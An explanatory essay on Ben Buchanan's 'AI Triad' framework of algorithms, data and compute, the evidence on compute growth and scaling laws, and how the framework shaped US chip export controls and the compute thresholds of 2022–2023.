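# Ben Buchanan's "The AI Triad" and US strategy on computing power

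## The paper and its three inputs to AI

The AI triad is the three inputs to machine learning: algorithms, data and computing power, or "compute". Machine learning software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by people, and nearly every prominent AI system of the past decade is built this way. Ben Buchanan introduced the term "AI triad" in August 2020 in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, when he was a professor at Georgetown University. He wrote for officials who have to make decisions about AI without having built any, and he sorted the measures a government can take by the input each one affects.

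The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Georgetown's school of foreign service, published the paper. Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's advanced research agency, founded the centre in January 2019. It planned to study AI and advanced computing for its first two years, according to the front matter of Hwang (2020), *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition*. Its readers were in government, and CSET reported that by its third anniversary its experts had received briefing requests from the Pentagon, the State Department, intelligence officials and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls.

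Buchanan came to AI from the study of cyber operations, the hacking that states do for espionage and sabotage, and at CSET he directed a project on AI and cybersecurity. In a late-2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said he turned towards AI around 2015, when he began to think it would have a broader impact. Between 2018 and 2020 he became convinced that computing power was "the fulcrum". In the summer of 2020, in Foreign Affairs' *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, he complained that policy debates dwelt on data and algorithms and treated compute as "a boring commodity". The triad paper is more of a primer. Its introduction, on CSET's website, warns that officials who do not understand AI will be slow to see its uses and will fail to notice what it cannot yet do.

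### The definition

Buchanan compresses the subject into 13 words: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

The opening phrase, "machine learning systems", excludes an older kind of AI, the expert system, which was favoured in the 1980s. Programmers built expert systems by writing down what human specialists knew in a form that a computer could process. Buchanan's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and drew heavily on knowledge that grandmasters had supplied. A machine-learning chess program starts from a stock of games, or from the rules alone, and learns which positions tend to win.

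"Use computing power" refers to chips doing arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. "To execute algorithms" refers to the procedures that the chips carry out. The words "that learn" distinguish these procedures from ordinary software, which treats its thousandth input the same way as its first. A learning algorithm changes its own internal numbers as it receives examples, and "from data" refers to the source of those examples.

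Computer scientists had long used the three-part division, as Buchanan acknowledges. Hwang had also argued, in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), that chips influence the pace of machine learning and the methods researchers choose. Buchanan's contribution was to apply the division to policy, where each input requires different tools, such as immigration rules for the people who write algorithms and export controls for chips. The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023), which cites Buchanan, replaces algorithms with skilled labor in the list, a small change since skilled people create algorithms.

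### Algorithms

Learning algorithms are grouped by the kind of feedback they get. Allen's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a primer for the US Defense Department, defines the main groups in plain language.

Supervised learning uses examples that people have labelled, such as aerial photographs marked "truck" or "no truck". Allen rates its performance very highly but warns that labels can be slow and expensive to obtain. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabelled data, for instance by grouping customers with similar habits. It performs worse in many applications but works where no labels exist. In reinforcement learning, the software acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts, so it gathers its own data by trial and error. The standard example is the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which trained by playing against itself, without any examples of human play,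 and beat its predecessor AlphaGo by 100 games to nil (Carchidi, *American AI Leadership Should Not Be Defined By Machine Learning*).

Today's language models fall into more than one of these categories. A model that learns to predict the next word of a text needs no human labeller, because the text itself contains the right answer, but the training otherwise looks like supervised learning. Developers then often add a round of reinforcement learning.

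The three families describe how a system gets feedback. The system that learns is now usually a neural network, and "deep learning", the branch of machine learning Buchanan concentrates on, means learning with networks of many layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. These weights make up most of the network's parameters. During training, the network makes a prediction, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats many thousands of times, each time with another batch of examples.

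This procedure makes neural networks opaque. Nobody wrote a rule that an auditor could look up, and what the network has learned is spread across millions or billions of numbers, few of which mean anything alone. An expert system, by contrast, can print the rule it applied. Buchanan lists the lack of transparency among AI's structural flaws, and it matters most where someone has to justify a decision, as in a court or a military targeting cell.

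### Data

A system that learns from data cannot learn what the data leaves out. A vision system trained only on daylight photographs may fail at dusk, however many it has seen. The same limit applies to organisations that hope to automate their work. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), a blog essay on where extra compute stops helping, points out that a company may define its goal precisely and still fail to automate its work because it has no data on the interactions that produce the result.

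Bias is a harder problem because a system can learn things from the data that nobody meant to teach it. Suppose a bank trains a system on the decisions of loan officers who for years turned down applicants from certain districts. The system will learn to turn them down too, but its output will look like neutral arithmetic. A course participant's summary of Buchanan's paper, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security*, quotes his phrase for this, "money laundering for bias".

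The same summary explains why the slogan "data is the new oil" misleads. One barrel of oil is roughly as useful as another, but data has to match the problem. A billion shopping records are no help in finding missile launchers in satellite images. The amount of data each country holds is therefore a poor guide to what either could build with it. In Foreign Affairs, Buchanan called the oil comparison a "trope" and added that it treats data as the only input. The comparison fits compute better, because the same chips can train a chatbot one month and a weather model the next. The think tank IAPS also observes in *Compute is a Strategic Resource* that compute, like oil, is concentrated in a few places.

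### Computing power

Buchanan supports his case for the importance of compute by citing "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers keep trying to build human expertise into their programs, and that simpler methods using more computation keep outperforming them. The lesson is bitter because building in one's own knowledge is satisfying and works for a while.

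Buchanan uses Deep Blue as an example of the knowledge-based era, but its victory in chess also supports Sutton's argument. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* recounts Sutton's view that computer chess was a victory for brute-force search on special hardware over approaches that relied on human knowledge. Both descriptions are partly right, because Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions and judged them by criteria that people had written. It did not learn chess from data as a neural network does, so it fits Buchanan's contrast between hand-coding and learning. As evidence about compute, though, it supports Sutton's view.

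OpenAI researchers estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. That is a little over 18 doublings in six years, or about one every four months. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have given an eightfold rise. Most of the growth must therefore have come from buying more chips, choosing more suitable ones and running them for longer.

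Lohn and Musser argued in *AI and Compute* (2022), a later CSET study, that such a pace could not last because budgets would run out. They estimated that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of the 2012 system that popularised deep learning, only double OpenAI's figure. Class slides from the Computer System Design Lab's *Computational Power and AI* show slower growth over longer periods, with compute doubling about every 5.7 months since around 2010, and about every 9.9 months for the largest models since 2015. At the 9.9-month rate, compute grows about 150-fold in six years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 machines, found that their performance grew at a similar pace, doubling every nine months between 2019 and 2025, while hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. The leading machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips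 and cost $7 billion.

Companies paid such sums because the returns had become predictable. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models, which describe how a model's error falls as compute, data and parameters grow. They found that error varies roughly as C^(−0.05), where C is the compute used efficiently, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11 percent. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that this paper "put real math" behind an intuition that few people then shared, and that the laws had held for the five years since. The laws are based on observation, and no theory guarantees them. IAPS notes that the link between compute and capability has lasted for over a decade, but that nobody knows for sure whether it will continue.

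### GPT-3 as a worked example

Buchanan illustrates the triad with GPT-3, the text generator OpenAI announced in May 2020. In his account, the engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them to about 540 gigabytes. They designed an algorithm with around 175 billion parameters to predict the next word, and ran it on high-performance computers for days. Some of the resulting text struck 88 percent of readers as convincingly human.

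The compute follows from the other two numbers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, four more operations. Training therefore costs about six operations per parameter per token:

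training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gives 300 billion training tokens. By the rule of thumb, six times 175 billion parameters times 300 billion tokens is 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The same paper reports the compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so the reported total is 3.14 × 10^23, within one percent of the estimate. A single machine running at that speed would have needed about ten years. Buchanan's phrase, "quadrillions of calculations", greatly understates the total, which is more than 300 million quadrillion.

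The result also supports Lohn and Musser's estimate. Carchidi puts the training compute of AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, at 4.7 × 10^17 operations. GPT-3 used about 670,000 times as much, close to Lohn and Musser's figure of 600,000.

The formula also shows how closely the inputs depend on one another. If OpenAI's engineers had had ten times as much text in 2020 but no more chips, they could have trained on all of it only by shrinking the model to a tenth of its size, or 17.5 billion parameters. With ten times the chips but no more text, they would have had to enlarge the model or train it on the same text again. Kaplan and colleagues found that error falls steadily when model size and data grow together, but with diminishing returns when either is held fixed.

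The formula leaves out algorithms, which determine how well a model performs for a given number of FLOP, known as algorithmic efficiency. Researchers also had to discover the best balance between parameters and tokens. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens for every parameter; GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two. By their rule, OpenAI would have made better use of its compute by training a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That would have required no extra chips, but more than three times as much text.

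One input can sometimes substitute for another. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games because it used compute to generate its own data by playing against itself. That works for Go because the rules are exact and the program can tell who has won. Most of what governments care about, from diplomacy to intelligence analysis, has no exact rules or automatic way to judge the result, so the data has to come from the real world.

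### Does the definition leave out too much of AI?

Buchanan's definition of AI begins "Machine learning systems", which invites the objection that AI is broader than machine learning. Writing in 2025 for the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, Carchidi argues that American officials have come to define leadership in AI by the data, computing power and energy that machine learning uses, and so tie national strategy to one "fundamentally limited paradigm". He does not mention Buchanan or the triad, but his criticism applies to both. He says Washington has made this kind of mistake before. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency launched its Strategic Computing programme, hoping to build a general expert system, and the programme had ended by 1993.

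Carchidi's technical case rests on reliability. On a block-stacking puzzle, OpenAI's o1-preview model solved 97.8 percent of problems in the standard version but 37.3 percent in a scrambled one. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that uses no machine learning, solved all of them using a fraction of the compute. He wants the government to fund neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic.

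The test results stop at o1 and its successor o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, and machine learning has advanced a long way since. Regardless of these results, a strategy built around the inputs to one method will work badly if a different method overtakes it.

Buchanan could reply that his definition describes how people were building AI in 2020 and allows for other ways of building it. He writes that the definition "first specifies a paradigm for modern AI", and then that the paper concentrates on the dominant form of machine learning. The triad would still have some use if AI moved toward neuro-symbolic methods. AlphaGo, which Carchidi counts as a partial precedent, paired its neural networks with a hand-built search procedure, and its larger version still ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. The triad fits a purely symbolic program less well, because such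 a program needs algorithms and some compute but uses rules written by people instead of training data.

The reply does not defend Buchanan's claim in the introduction that his 13 words capture "everything policymakers need to know" about the technology. An official who took that literally would have no reason to watch for the next paradigm. In its own glossary, CSET more cautiously calls AI a broad term with "no single authoritative definition". A guide for policymakers from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, adopts Buchanan's triad as an account of the technologies that make AI possible, but describes AI itself as "an often ill-defined goal". On that reading, the triad describes what current systems need and leaves open what a later one might need.

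## From three inputs to export controls

Buchanan argues that if one input matters more than the others, a government should favour policies that change its own supply of that input or a rival's.

If algorithms matter most, the scarce resource is the people who devise them, and the government can get more of them through visas for foreign researchers, training for domestic ones and enough university faculty to teach both. The Aspen Institute (2024) reasons the same way in a policy paper that uses the triad, and suggests raising the cap on H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers, or creating a new visa for AI researchers. US policy has since moved in the other direction. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security* recounts that the government introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B applications in September 2025, and that a month later China launched a visa for foreign scientists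 and engineers that requires no sponsor.

If data matters most, governments can control access to it, improve its quality and correct its bias. They hold medical records, satellite images and intelligence archives that no company could collect, and they decide who may train AI on this data. They can also pay for cleaning and labelling, or require developers to disclose a data set's known failures.

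Hwang argued in June 2020 that authoritarian states can gather data more easily than democracies. He gave the example of SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company that obtained large collections of faces by working with the government on surveillance. He thought democracies should therefore fund methods that need less real-world data. A country short of one input can try to need less of it. A Chinese company that cannot buy enough chips, for example, has a strong reason to look for algorithms that use fewer.

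If compute matters most, a government should secure its own supply of chips, consider restricting a rival's, and help university researchers pay for computing time. Buchanan doubted in Foreign Affairs that any academic group could have afforded to build GPT-3, and he expected research to move towards large companies if costs kept rising. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) has the same worry about today's chip prices. It wants Congress to spend significantly more on the National AI Research Resource, a federal program to give researchers computing power.

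Buchanan treats the ranking of the three inputs as an academic question. A government can often leave it unsettled, since it can issue visas and subsidise chip factories in the same year. The ranking matters more when one policy interferes with another. Flynn describes such a case in the CSET brief *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Controls on AI software would restrict what researchers in America could share with foreign colleagues, which would make American laboratories less attractive to the people a talent policy is meant to bring in.

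### Are people a fourth input?

Hwang had listed a fourth input, talent, two months before Buchanan published his three. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) adopts the triad by name but adds human capital alongside it, because people have to produce and combine the other three inputs. One of its examples is the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. The Transformer's inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had, so the advance came from their ideas.

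Buchanan's placement of talent under algorithms fits the Transformer well but fits chip designers and data-centre operators badly. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025), written in the Biden White House, counts both groups among the skilled workers AI needs. Buchanan himself, in Foreign Affairs, lists a lack of experienced engineers among the reasons that China's chip industry, which planners set out to build in 1977, was still behind decades later. An official who looked for talent only under algorithms could easily forget the visas that a new chip factory depends on. It would be better to count people as a requirement of all three inputs, as Sastry and colleagues do.

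In mid-2022, CSET surveyed AI researchers about whether talent or compute is the tighter limit. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey. CSET compiled a list of 27,172 US-based authors from 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and added 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, so fewer than one in fifty of the people listed took part. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked in universities.

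When asked about their most significant recent project, 90 percent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success. Only 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51 percent of unique data. If their budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire people, while about a fifth would first buy computing power. Respondents also rejected or abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or colleagues than because they lacked compute. Still, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute, though 43 percent had never turned one down for that reason.

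Respondents also expected compute to matter less in the future. While 59 percent strongly agreed that it had driven the past decade's progress, 40 percent strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31 to 53 percent.

CSET concluded in 2023 that compute is not an "all-purpose lever" and that governments should combine compute policies with talent policies. Musser, who led the survey report, suspected that politicians preferred chip policies because talent policies "can be politically charged or slow to bear fruit". He also warned against designing policy around a few "anomalous" language models.

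The survey is good evidence about ordinary American AI researchers a few months before ChatGPT appeared, but much weaker evidence about export controls. The controls target the few organisations that train the largest models, and the respondents whose work was closest to that, the heaviest users of compute, were the most worried about getting enough. All the respondents also came from a country where anyone with the money could buy the best chips. Researchers who have never been denied chips will tend to name some other constraint, and their answers cannot show how much being denied them would hurt.

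The results bear more directly on the lever of academic computing. Academics reported about as many hours of chip use on their largest projects as industry researchers did, though possibly on cheaper chips. Gelles and colleagues suspect that heavy users would be the most eager to use any new public computing resource. If so, a subsidy could widen the gaps it was meant to close.

### The argument in Foreign Affairs

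In the same month as the paper, August 2020, Buchanan took a side on the question he had left open there. His article in Foreign Affairs appeared under the subtitle "Computing Power, Not Data, Is the Secret to Tech Dominance". He had already come to believe that compute was the fulcrum, so the paper's neutrality probably reflects its purpose as a primer. The argument of the article runs roughly as follows:

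1. Progress in AI depends on compute.
2. The United States and its allies dominate the supply of compute.
3. China has to import it.
4. By withholding it, the United States and its allies could therefore slow China's progress in AI.

To show that AI depends on compute, Buchanan cites the growth of training runs and GPT-3, whose data and algorithm "would have been useless without" enormous computing power. The chips would have been just as useless without the text, so the example shows that compute is necessary but gives no reason to rank it above the other two inputs. His better reason is that China already "does well" in data and algorithms but lags in advanced electronics. So compute deserves priority because America has an advantage in it, and this would hold even if all three inputs contributed equally to the finished system. Feith relied on the same comparison in June 2026, in testimony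 published by the Hudson Institute. He argued that China has strengths in talent and energy, but that compute is likely to be decisive and America leads in it.

Buchanan reports that American companies dominate chip-design software and that the leading chip factories are in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. He adds that firms from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States hold more than 90 percent of the market for chip-manufacturing equipment. Flynn puts the American share at 47 percent, the Japanese at 30 and the Dutch at 17. New factories cost upward of $20 billion, which keeps most newcomers out.

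The allies' share of the whole equipment market matters less here than whether each indispensable machine has a supplier outside the alliance. At least one machine needed for the most advanced chips has no such supplier. Sastry and colleagues note that TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the best AI chips and depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns and which only ASML of the Netherlands produces. This strengthens Buchanan's case for export controls against China but leaves Washington with less power to enforce them alone, because American firms sell less than half of the equipment and none of those machines. In Buchanan's own example, the Trump administration kept a $150 million machine out of China in 2018 by pressuring the Dutch government, and the machine could have been shipped if the Dutch had refused.

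China imported 84 percent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of those produced in China, which left Chinese companies with about 8 percent of the total. A national fund set up in 2014 was supposed to help raise domestic supply to 80 percent of demand by 2030. But these figures cover computer chips in general, and a country could make all its own chips for washing machines and still import every chip it used for AI, or the reverse. Buchanan's evidence that Chinese factories ran mostly on Western designs, software and equipment is more useful, because it shows that even the chips China counts as its own depended on the West.

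The conclusion is the weakest step in the argument. Buchanan hopes that controls will slow China's AI development and also "ensure its reliance on existing producers". These aims are compatible in the short run, but a country that cannot buy from existing producers stops relying on them as soon as it can. Over time, controls effective enough to hurt China also give Chinese firms a captive market. Buchanan acknowledges that a lack of Western competition "could simply help China build its industry in the long run". He gives a similar warning about chip controls in the paper, so the two texts differ more over whether to recommend a course of action despite the risk than over the risk itself.

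### Why equipment before chips

To address the risk, Buchanan proposes restricting the machines that make chips, which China is less likely to be able to develop alone. He adds that time to act is probably running out. Flynn had come to prefer the same approach six months earlier, after comparing the likely effects of US controls on each part of the AI supply chain.

Flynn argues that controls on general-purpose AI software would fail because companies give most of it away online and want it to spread. He compares such software to a machine shop in which engineers make specialised tools. Shutting foreigners out would mostly hurt the Americans who benefit from their contributions. Specialised military software and sensitive military data are suitable targets for controls, but existing rules already covered them.

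That division is outdated in one respect. Flynn assumed that a trained system performs a single narrow task, and therefore that general-purpose software was untrained and harmless by itself. Three months after the brief was published, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a trained system that could translate, answer questions and write stories. Such a model is both trained and general-purpose, and none of the brief's recommendations fit it.

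Flynn thinks hardware controls have to come in the right order to work. If Washington blocks chips but allows exports of the machines that make them, Chinese firms can use the machines to make their own replacements. In Flynn's example, US controls stopped Intel from shipping Xeon processors for a Chinese supercomputer, so Chinese engineers turned to a locally designed processor, the SW26010. Within a year and a half it was running TaihuLight, which was the world's fastest supercomputer for two years. The Chinese chip industry gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that would have gone to Intel. It may have made the processors on equipment imported under a BIS programme for approved buyers.

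The machines are much harder to copy. ASML, which Flynn describes without naming, built only a few dozen lithography machines a year, at $116 million each, and could not keep up with orders despite decades of experience. Machines that large and rare are also hard to smuggle.

Flynn also points out that China had not built substitutes on any scale in response to some equipment controls that existed before 2020, but this evidence is less convincing. By Flynn's own account, the government usually granted licences for machines a generation or two behind the best. Chinese factories could still buy most of what they wanted, so their response to these lenient rules is a poor guide to how they would respond to strict ones.

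In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch (2024) extends the warning about chips to chipmaking equipment. He argues that equipment controls encourage China to develop its own tools and buy from suppliers in third countries, and that the lost business weakens American toolmakers. One reply, in Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, is that Beijing identified advanced chips as a strategic vulnerability more than a decade ago and has pursued self-sufficiency ever since, whether or not it could import. The 2014 fund supports this. But controls may still speed up that effort, because Chinese toolmakers find customers more easily when those customers cannot buy elsewhere.

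The case for restricting chipmaking equipment first is that China may learn to build both chips and the machines that make them, but the machines should take it longer. The restriction achieves that longer delay only if it covers the machines that matter. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) finds that the allies have kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, but that Chinese chipmakers continue to acquire and adapt an older generation of machines.

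### Why hardware is easier to control

Sastry and colleagues make a more general version of Flynn's contrast between software that anyone can download and machines that fill a room. They rate each input on four properties that affect whether a government can control it: whether outsiders can detect it, whether its owner can exclude others from using it, whether anyone can measure it, and whether a few suppliers dominate it.

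| Input | Ease of detection | Ease of exclusion | Ease of measurement | Concentration of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, but physical facts support most of the ratings for compute. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its building needs permits and a power connection. An inspector can count the chips and look up how fast each one runs. While one company is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it.

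Data and algorithms are hard to withhold from others. Once someone has published a method, anyone can easily copy it, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues cite the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to measure, since citation counts favour older researchers, and a free country can do little to stop people from thinking or moving. It can more easily attract researchers than deny them to a rival, so talent policy and export controls are not really substitutes.

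Sastry and colleagues admit that their focus on deep learning, which uses far more compute than some older methods, inclines them to find compute important. Detection is also limited, because a satellite may find a data centre without revealing what its owner runs there, and some useful or dangerous systems need little compute.

The concentration of suppliers is the property most open to change. Chips will continue to draw power and inspectors will always be able to count them, but the number of suppliers depends on the market, and export controls give China a reason to develop its own. If Chinese firms learned to build chipmaking machines themselves, Washington could no longer withhold chips from China, even though it could still count them.

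## Buchanan in the White House and the rules on computing power

Buchanan joined the White House in 2021, within a year of arguing for controls in Foreign Affairs. He served as Director for Technology and National Security on the National Security Council, the president's foreign and defence policy staff. In June 2023 he became White House Special Advisor for AI, in the chief of staff's office, a role he held until President Biden left office in January 2025. That job covered domestic policy and some diplomacy. In an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), he described talks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 and said they had not changed the chip controls.

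### The making of the October 2022 controls

Buchanan arrived with a small group who already shared his conviction about compute. He told ChinaTalk that they were Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, both from CSET, Teddy Collins, and Chris McGuire, who had led research at a commission on AI that Congress had set up. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a history based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, adds Matheny, CSET's founder. Several of those officials regard Chhabra as a key architect of the policy, because he won the cooperation of the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State.

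From the presidential transition onwards, the group had instructions to work on chipmaking equipment, which Buchanan and Flynn had wanted to restrict first. The officials extended that plan to include controls on AI chips. To stop foreign companies from selling China the same chips, they used the foreign direct product rule, under which the US government claims authority over goods made anywhere with American technology. The Trump administration had used this rule in 2020, after its first restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei failed because suppliers shipped from outside the United States. For equipment, the Biden officials relied instead on persuading the Netherlands and Japan to impose their own controls.

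Biden had approved the plan by early 2022 but told his staff to "use a scalpel". The talks with the allies went slowly, and Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip. In August, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with military exercises around the island. Later that month, officials privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China. On September 16, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, explained the thinking in a speech, saying that it was no longer enough to stay "a couple of generations ahead" in technologies such as chips and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". BIS issued the rules on October 7. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow.

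Buchanan told ChinaTalk that his view was "always maximalist", but that someone in Sullivan's position had other concerns to balance. He recalled a colleague calling him "Professor Buchanan" in a meeting and telling him that he had worked out the theory and that government was practice. He said the theory had been ready since 2019 or 2020, and that process caused most of the delay. He thought some process was fair, given the value of the technology and the size of the country losing access to it.

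The published reasons were mainly about weapons and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists AI as one of several uses of advanced chips, alongside designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and tracking Chinese citizens. The rule also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations, four of which the bureau had linked to supercomputers believed to support work on nuclear explosives. Buchanan maintains that every word of this was true and that the policy made sense without any assumption about very powerful AI. He also says he arrived with beliefs about AI and compute that he "couldn't prove to anyone". The officials probably chose reasons that other departments would accept without having to accept the scaling laws.

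When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, the emphasis had changed. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) names "frontier AI models" as a direct concern, whose uses range from battlefield decision-making to cyber attacks.

### The 2022 test and the H800

BIS had to define an "advanced" chip in numbers that an exporter could check. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded two limits at once.

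The first limit was on processing performance, which an exporter calculates by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The second limit was on the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes a second. BIS had evidently set both limits just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100. Nvidia rates the chip at 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

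Link speed matters because no single chip can train a large model. Developers divide the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results and have to wait when the links are slow. Engineers can reduce the waiting by arranging the work so that chips communicate less, but they can make up for slower arithmetic only by buying more chips.

The rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could comply by lowering one. It sold China the A800, an A100 with links cut to 400 gigabytes a second. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* quotes the company's assurance that nobody could reprogram the chip to exceed the limit. Production had begun in the third quarter of 2022, before BIS published the rule. The H800, an H100 with slower links, followed in 2023. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for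 export to China called H800* puts the link speed at around 300 gigabytes a second, about half the H100's, while other reports give 400. Either speed was legal, although the chip's processing performance was more than three times the limit.

BIS concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Chinese companies could buy the H800 for nearly seven months before the ban, according to *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP.

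### The 2023 test and the H20

The October 2023 rule dropped link speed as a criterion. Any data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which was enough to ban both the A800 and the H800.

BIS also wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying several smaller chips in place of one large one. Three chips that each score 1,600 do as much arithmetic as one that scores 4,800. But a limit of 1,600 alone would have caught gaming chips and discontinued models, as CSET explains in its guide to the rule. BIS therefore added performance density, which is processing performance divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. A high density indicates a modern, efficient chip. The result was a test with two levels for data-centre chips:

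- A chip needs a full licence if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- A less powerful chip needs advance notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object to a sale to China, if it scores between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). Its processing performance is therefore 296 × 8, or 2,368, about one percent below the 2,400 threshold. Its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia kept the H100's large piece of silicon but removed most of its arithmetic capacity, which lowered both performance and density because the area stayed the same. The table applies both tests to the five chips.

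| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 300–400 | 19.4 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Allowed | Allowed |

The H20 was a poor chip for training, with less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but a very good one for running a finished model. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, calculated that it would be over 20 percent faster than the H100 at this work. A language model has to read its parameters from memory to write each word, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, about a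 fifth more than the H100's 3.35, and neither version of the test measured memory speed.

Officials disagreed about how strict the rules should be. The Wire China recounts that during the 2023 revision, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and three other departments refused. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, favoured tightening the rules in other ways, including widening their geographic reach. The revised rule covered 43 more countries and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. CSET pointed out that those companies could still rent restricted chips from cloud providers abroad.

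Buchanan told ChinaTalk that, given another chance, he would have used the 2023 density measure in 2022 and restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier. The density measure would have helped less than he suggests. The H800 exceeded the performance limit, so BIS could have caught it in 2022 by leaving out the link-speed condition. The density measure closes a separate gap for smaller chips, and the H20 was within the density limit anyway. Earlier limits on memory would have hurt Chinese chip designers, who need it for their own AI processors. BIS imposed such limits in December 2024. To stop the H20, BIS would have had to add a limit on memory speed to the test for finished chips.

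He also named the larger alternative of banning chipmaking equipment through the foreign direct product rule without waiting for the Dutch and Japanese. That would have been closer to the priority he set in 2020, but it would have done more diplomatic damage.

### A threshold for training runs

While the export rules covered chips, the executive order on AI that Biden signed in October 2023 also covered training runs. Developers had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its parameters from theft and how it performed in safety tests. That threshold is about 320 times the compute used to train GPT-3. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, working at 40 percent of its rated 16-bit speed, would have needed almost five months to reach it, and no model known at the time had been trained with that much compute. For models trained mainly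 on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, about a third of GPT-3's compute. The order also required reports on any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s. All these thresholds were provisional and would apply only until the Commerce Department set its own.

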